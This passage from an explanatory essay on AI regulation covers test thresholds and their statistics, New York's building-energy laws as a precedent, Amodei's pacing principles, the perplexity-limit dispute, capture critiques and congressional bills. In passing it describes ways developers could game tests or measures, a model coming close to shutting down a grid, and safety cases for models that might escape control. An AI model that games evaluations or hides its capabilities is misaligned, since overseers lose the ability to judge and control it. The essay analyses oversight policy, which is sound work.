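A numerical threshold set in advance removes that argument. Suppose a law bars release if a model succeeds in more than 5 percent of runs. With 20 runs, one success is allowed, so the model with three near misses passes easily. A worse model, with a true success rate of 10 percent, twice the limit, still has a 39 percent chance of succeeding no more than once. If the company may repeat the whole test and submit the best of three attempts, that model's chance of passing rises to about 77 percent without anyone falsifying a result.

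A stricter law could require the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 5 percent. That takes 59 runs without a success. The inconclusive result would block the release until the developer had tested more, which gives it a reason to run longer tests. But a model with a true rate of 3 percent, which is under the limit, would succeed at least once in 59 runs about 83 percent of the time. The developer would need a few hundred runs to show that the model qualified.

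Both versions depend on who sets the test conditions. If the company chooses when each run ends, it can stop an hour before the model is likely to succeed. A legislature would have to set the time limit, specify the tools and require the company to report every attempt, and all of these rules may be out of date a year later. Outsiders would also need to watch for a cluster of results just below the limit, the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

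A regulator can avoid some of this by using judgement. For example, an official who sees three near misses can ask for longer runs, whatever the success rate. But in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An official with the same access would face the same uncertainty while a company pressed for a decision.

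A waiting period doesn't require anyone to interpret a test result. It begins when the company has a significantly stronger model, whatever the tests show, so the company gains nothing by weakening them. But the company might divide one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was significant. When the period ends, the company may go ahead regardless of the results, unless an official can extend the wait.

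### From energy reports to emissions caps in New York

Legislators can start without a limit and add one later. New York City collected data on its buildings for a decade before it imposed a limit.

New York City's Local Law 84 of 2009 required owners of large buildings, generally those over 50,000 square feet, to report their energy and water use every year, and the city published the figures. The law did not limit consumption. The city later extended the reporting requirement to buildings over 25,000 square feet. Local Law 97 of 2019 then capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most buildings of that size, starting in 2024, with much tighter caps from 2030. An owner who exceeds the cap faces a penalty of up to $268 for each metric ton over it, or up to $268,000 for a year in which a building exceeds its cap by 1,000 tons.

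Estimates of what reporting alone achieved vary widely. Meng, Hsu and Han (2017), in *Estimating energy savings from benchmarking policies in New York City*, found that energy use per square foot fell 6 percent after three years and 14 percent after four. They relied on data that the law itself created, so they lacked a good record of earlier consumption, a problem New York's bias audits share. Palmer and Walls (2015) found that office owners' utility spending fell only about 3 percent in New York and three other cities with similar laws. This smaller estimate is easier to believe because older records of utility spending existed.

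A companion law, Local Law 87, required owners to commission an energy audit every ten years and tune up existing equipment, but not to carry out the larger improvements the auditor recommended. *The impact of mandatory energy audits on building energy use* (Kontokosta, Spiegel-Feld and Papadopoulos, 2020) estimated that the law cut energy use by about 2.5 percent in apartment buildings and 4.9 percent in offices. These savings were far too small for a city that wanted to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

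The effect of the caps is harder to measure because they have applied only since 2024. In 2023 the city said that 11 percent of covered buildings were still above the first caps, about half the share when the law passed. Some owners had probably acted early to avoid penalties. But the pandemic had also emptied offices, and the city had changed how it calculated the caps, so the fall doesn't reliably measure the law's effect.

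The reported data shaped those caps. The city knew how much buildings of each type emitted, so legislators could set initial limits that affected roughly the worst fifth of buildings and later limits that affected most of them. The first building categories were too crude, and in 2022 the Department of Buildings replaced them with about 60 property types taken from the software that owners used for their reports. The political will for the caps came from the city's climate goals, but the data let legislators write a limit that most owners could meet at first.

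AI disclosure would be much harder to turn into limits this way. Energy meters measure the same thing in every building every year, and an owner can't easily fool one. Frontier developers run different tests on different models, so ten years of California's transparency reports might not give legislators one series of comparable numbers. New York also took 15 years to move from its first reporting law to a binding cap.

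### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive wants limits much sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
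3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices worked as described.
4. **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

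The power to block a model is the part that most directly ties a response to a result. Officials would not have to use it, though, so they could read an alarming result and do nothing. "Unacceptable" risk is also no more precise than the "unreasonable" risk in California's vetoed SB 1047. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that any process could prevent disputes while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

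In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, arguing that less careful rivals would keep going. Amodei's case for legislation starts from the same problem. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports his warning that the public would be in danger if even one company didn't go along. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day version of the wait and postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, so it isn't an example of a company acting on a bad result.

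Critics who want AI to slow down think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their estimate, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

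Lifland used the same model, so the two analyses don't confirm each other. In Lifland's projection, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A single six-week delay to a training run, with research continuing, delays automation by only two or three days. These numbers are all medians from very uncertain forecasts. They also leave out another benefit of waiting, the time to investigate a result like the three near misses before the model helps build its successor.

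Amodei also says that federal rules should mainly be a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Otherwise, a federal law could weaken existing pressure on companies. The liability point matters if judges treat safety paperwork as proof of care, as they did with employers' equal opportunity offices. Without that protection, a developer whose model passed a government test could still have to show in court that it had been careful.

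### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over how to measure them

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

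The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625 and its square root is 0.25. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is about the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

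Under Pachocki's plan, developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The plan sets a threshold and a fixed consequence in advance, but companies would adopt it themselves. A company that kept the commitment would have to stop at some point, so Downes, who writes about education technology, was too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But an "evolving" limit is only as firm as the process for changing it, and a company that both sets the milestone and judges whether it has been reached could cross the limit whenever it liked.

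California's threshold is based on computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of it. Measuring perplexity would detect these improvements, which current laws miss. For this reason, a member of METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

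On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to collaborate, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Kaplan argued that the measure is easy to game, and that it misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A limit on pretraining would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, Kaplan argued, so models could keep getting more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

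Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, and that it is harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe. Pachocki had already conceded several problems, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. The unclear grid test shows why the second problem matters, because nobody could tell from a model's perplexity whether it was an hour away from shutting down the grid.

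### Two versions of the capture charge

Some opponents object to Amodei's plan because of who proposed it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

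The charge has some merit. The people who know most about any testing standard will work for the companies it covers, and large companies can bear the costs more easily. OpenAI's request to California drew the same objection. But the speed limit would restrict Anthropic's own most capable models, and a company trying to dominate its rivals would have easier ways to do it.

Others fear that companies would capture the process of judging whether a model was safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises schemes in which a company must argue convincingly that its model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt if outside auditors aren't convinced. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure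 to let development continue. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover thinks companies would probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover adds that blocking deployments would discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as hacking tests, and that a company near a dangerous threshold may not be able to stop in time. The essay proposes temporary limits that don't depend on test results. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or cut their spending on computing for that research to zero or to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026.

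Limits like these give developers no reason to run weaker tests or steer the results. But they would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, and reassuring test results would not loosen a company's limits. Officials would also have to defend numbers that weren't based on evidence. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody has agreed on what pacing means or how to enforce it, and that without better mechanisms policymakers will "reach for a flawed version tomorrow".

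### Conditions for release in Congress

The federal bill that comes closest to making release conditional on testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part but would not need a particular result, so the company with the unclear grid test could comply by handing over the model and the information the department requested.

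The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. That is a poor exchange if the audits carry no consequence, because California and New York could not add one during the suspension. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

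Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October. They include a federal role in testing. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now work with Democrats on safety, but overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
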